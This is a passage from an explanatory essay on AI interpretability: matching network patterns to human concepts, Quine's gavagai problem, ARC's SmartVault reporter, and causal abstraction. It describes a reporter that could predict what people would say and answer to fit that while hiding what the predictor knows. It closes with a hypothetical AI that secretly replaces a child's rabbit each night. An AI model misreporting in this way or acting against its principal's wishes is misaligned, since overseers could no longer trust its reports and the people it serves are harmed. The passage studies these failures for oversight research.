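The same study includes an experiment on value concepts. The researchers wanted to change how a model behaves in certain situations without training it on that behaviour, so they trained it to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it. With the lens, they now found words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in those situations, and removing the patterns for these words largely undid the improvement.

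Altering the representation therefore changed the behaviour, which is more than a probe can show. But the result doesn't establish that the model's concept of honesty covers the same cases as a person's. Suppose an adviser tells a client that a fund has never lost money and leaves out that it opened last week. Many people would call this dishonest. A model whose "honest" means "contains no false statement" would behave well in most situations but still approve of the adviser. Removing that concept would make the model's behaviour worse, as in the experiment.

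To tell these concepts apart, researchers would have to compare the pattern with people's judgments on cases where the usual signs of honesty conflict. The same goes for fairness, where equal shares and shares according to need often coincide, and for harm, where a surgeon's cut looks much like an attacker's. People will disagree about some cases, and a pattern that matched their average verdict might not match any one person's concept, so researchers would need to keep the individual answers. They would also have to alter the pattern in the disputed cases to check that the model uses the concept there too.

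### Rabbits and rabbit parts

All these studies look for a match between a network's patterns and human concepts. A match proves less the more alternative matches would fit equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960).

Quine imagines a linguist who visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in a rabbit's life", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that gavagai, but she would first have to translate "same". If she translates it as "belonging to the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit parts too. Quine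 concludes that several translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

Philosophers ask whether a pattern that is active for horses, and also for cows on a dark night, represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow at night" and is never wrong. A similar question arises for networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of what varies together, like those behind the Platonic hypothesis, can't settle such questions, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

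A forum reply to ARC's report on the SmartVault makes a related argument using logic. An interpretation, in the logical sense, assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each description, and these assignments determine which sentences are true. Someone who trains a reporter is in effect searching for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes people's answers true, but incorrect interpretations can do this too. For example, we can start with the correct interpretation and swap diamonds with eggs, so that "diamond" refers to the predictor's eggs and "egg" to its diamonds. If we also adjust every description to match, so that "hard" covers whatever corresponds to a hard thing under the swap, every sentence that was true stays true.

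A reporter could thus follow its own dictionary exactly and still tell people nothing they want to know. It could even predict what a person would say and then construct an interpretation that makes those statements true. Logicians know how to construct such an interpretation, because Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

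### Sixteen maps, of which four survive

The number of possible translations grows quickly with the number of internal states. Suppose the factory's predictor has only four internal states, and we want to know in which of them the river is polluted. A translation assigns yes or no to each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible translations. People label the two states they are sure about.

| State | Solvent in the water | Foam on the water | Label for "polluted" |
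|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | none |
| 4 | no | yes | none |

(In state 4, the foam comes from rotting leaves and is harmless.)

Each label halves the number of translations, which leaves four. They differ in what they say about states 3 and 4.

| Remaining translation | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted means solvent | yes | no |
| Polluted means foam | no | yes |
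| Polluted means both together | no | no |
| Polluted means either one | yes | yes |

All four translations fit the labels perfectly. In general, if a predictor has *n* states and *m* of them are labeled, 2^(*n* − *m*) translations fit the labels. A predictor that tracks 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so with a thousand of them labeled, more than 2^1,000,000 translations would still fit.

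Most of these translations are lists of unrelated answers that no simple rule could produce, so nobody chooses among them all with equal probability. The obvious response is to limit how complicated a translation may be. If it may read only one of the 20 facts, or the opposite of one, there are 40 possible translations. When the facts vary independently, each label eliminates about half of the wrong translations, so after ten labels we would expect an average of about 0.04 wrong translations to remain.

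In the four-state example, the limit works less well. Linear probes, the usual choice, can express each of the four remaining translations as a weighted sum of the two facts, so restricting ourselves to them eliminates none. Letting the translation use only one fact eliminates "both" and "either". But "solvent" and "foam" are equally simple, so no limit on complexity can eliminate one and keep the other. They are one-bit versions of the direct translator and the human simulator from ARC's problem.

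### Testing a match by intervention

We can separate the two by intervening on the predictor's state. Changing it from 1 to 3 adds solvent but no foam, while changing it from 1 to 4 adds only foam. If only the first change makes the predictor forecast more liver disease in the villages' medical records, then it models the solvent as the cause of the illness, and we have a reason to translate that part of its state as what people worry about. The Anthropic researchers reasoned similarly when they replaced the spider with an ant inside the model and checked how many legs it reported.

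The general method is called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm in human terms, such as "identify the animal, then look up its legs", and map its steps to patterns in the network. The proposal passes if changing a pattern in the network always has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm.

Passing is also easy if any map is allowed. Suppose someone claims our predictor uses the rule "foam causes liver disease", and he maps "foam" to states 2 and 3, the two with solvent. The predictor then forecasts illness whenever we set his "foam" to yes, and doesn't when we set it to no. His rule passes every intervention, even though he has only mislabeled solvent as foam.

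Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they regard as reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from causal abstraction unless we restrict the map. For example, if the network's activations still distinguish every possible input, a powerful enough map can recover the input from them and perform the algorithm's computation itself.

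Most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, which prevents the worst of this. But a network might encode some concepts in a way that a linear map can't read. More powerful maps will find more of these concepts, but also more that the network doesn't encode. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Research on convergence involves the same choice of maps. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that this research claims networks share a representation up to some transformation, and that different methods allow different transformations.

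As a control, researchers can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to the trained network with scrambled labels, as Gröger and colleagues scrambled the captions. If the map does equally well in the control, the match is not evidence of what the network has learned.

Researchers can also choose the map before they run the test. The Jacobian lens largely does this, because its direction for "France" comes from an average over 1,000 general prompts and not from questions about France. That one direction then changed the answers to several different questions in the right way. A wrong match would be unlikely to do that, though the success rate was 76 in 192, so the lens may fit some concepts badly.

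The man who calls solvent "foam" makes a different mistake, which neither a simple map nor an intervention exposes. We can refute him with the forecast video for state 3, which shows no foam on the water even though his "foam" is present. Some words have to connect to things people can observe, and other words get their meaning partly through those words. The reply to ARC's report suggests the history of a network's concepts as another source of evidence. People named Neptune in 1846, and the name has referred to that planet ever since because speakers passed it on. Similarly, researchers could watch for when a pattern for cats first appears during training and follow it as the network changes. The reply proposes training the reporter on the explanations of experts who study networks in this way, but concedes that the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

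### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity will remain, but much of it is harmless. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" both apply in every situation that any plan could bring about, then a plan that looks good under one translation also looks good under the other. Solvent and foam are different because a factory can easily produce one without the other. So a translation needs to agree with the others that fit only in the situations an AI's plans might bring about.

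Quine's third candidate, a stage of a rabbit, could lead an AI to act against a person's wishes. Suppose a father tells an AI that his daughter should have a rabbit in the morning, and the AI's nearest concept is a rabbit stage. Each night it could replace the rabbit with a healthier one that looks the same. There would still be a rabbit stage in the hutch every morning, so the replacements would be consistent with every label the father gave for a single morning. He would object, because his daughter loves the original rabbit, but the AI could learn this only from an answer about two mornings together.
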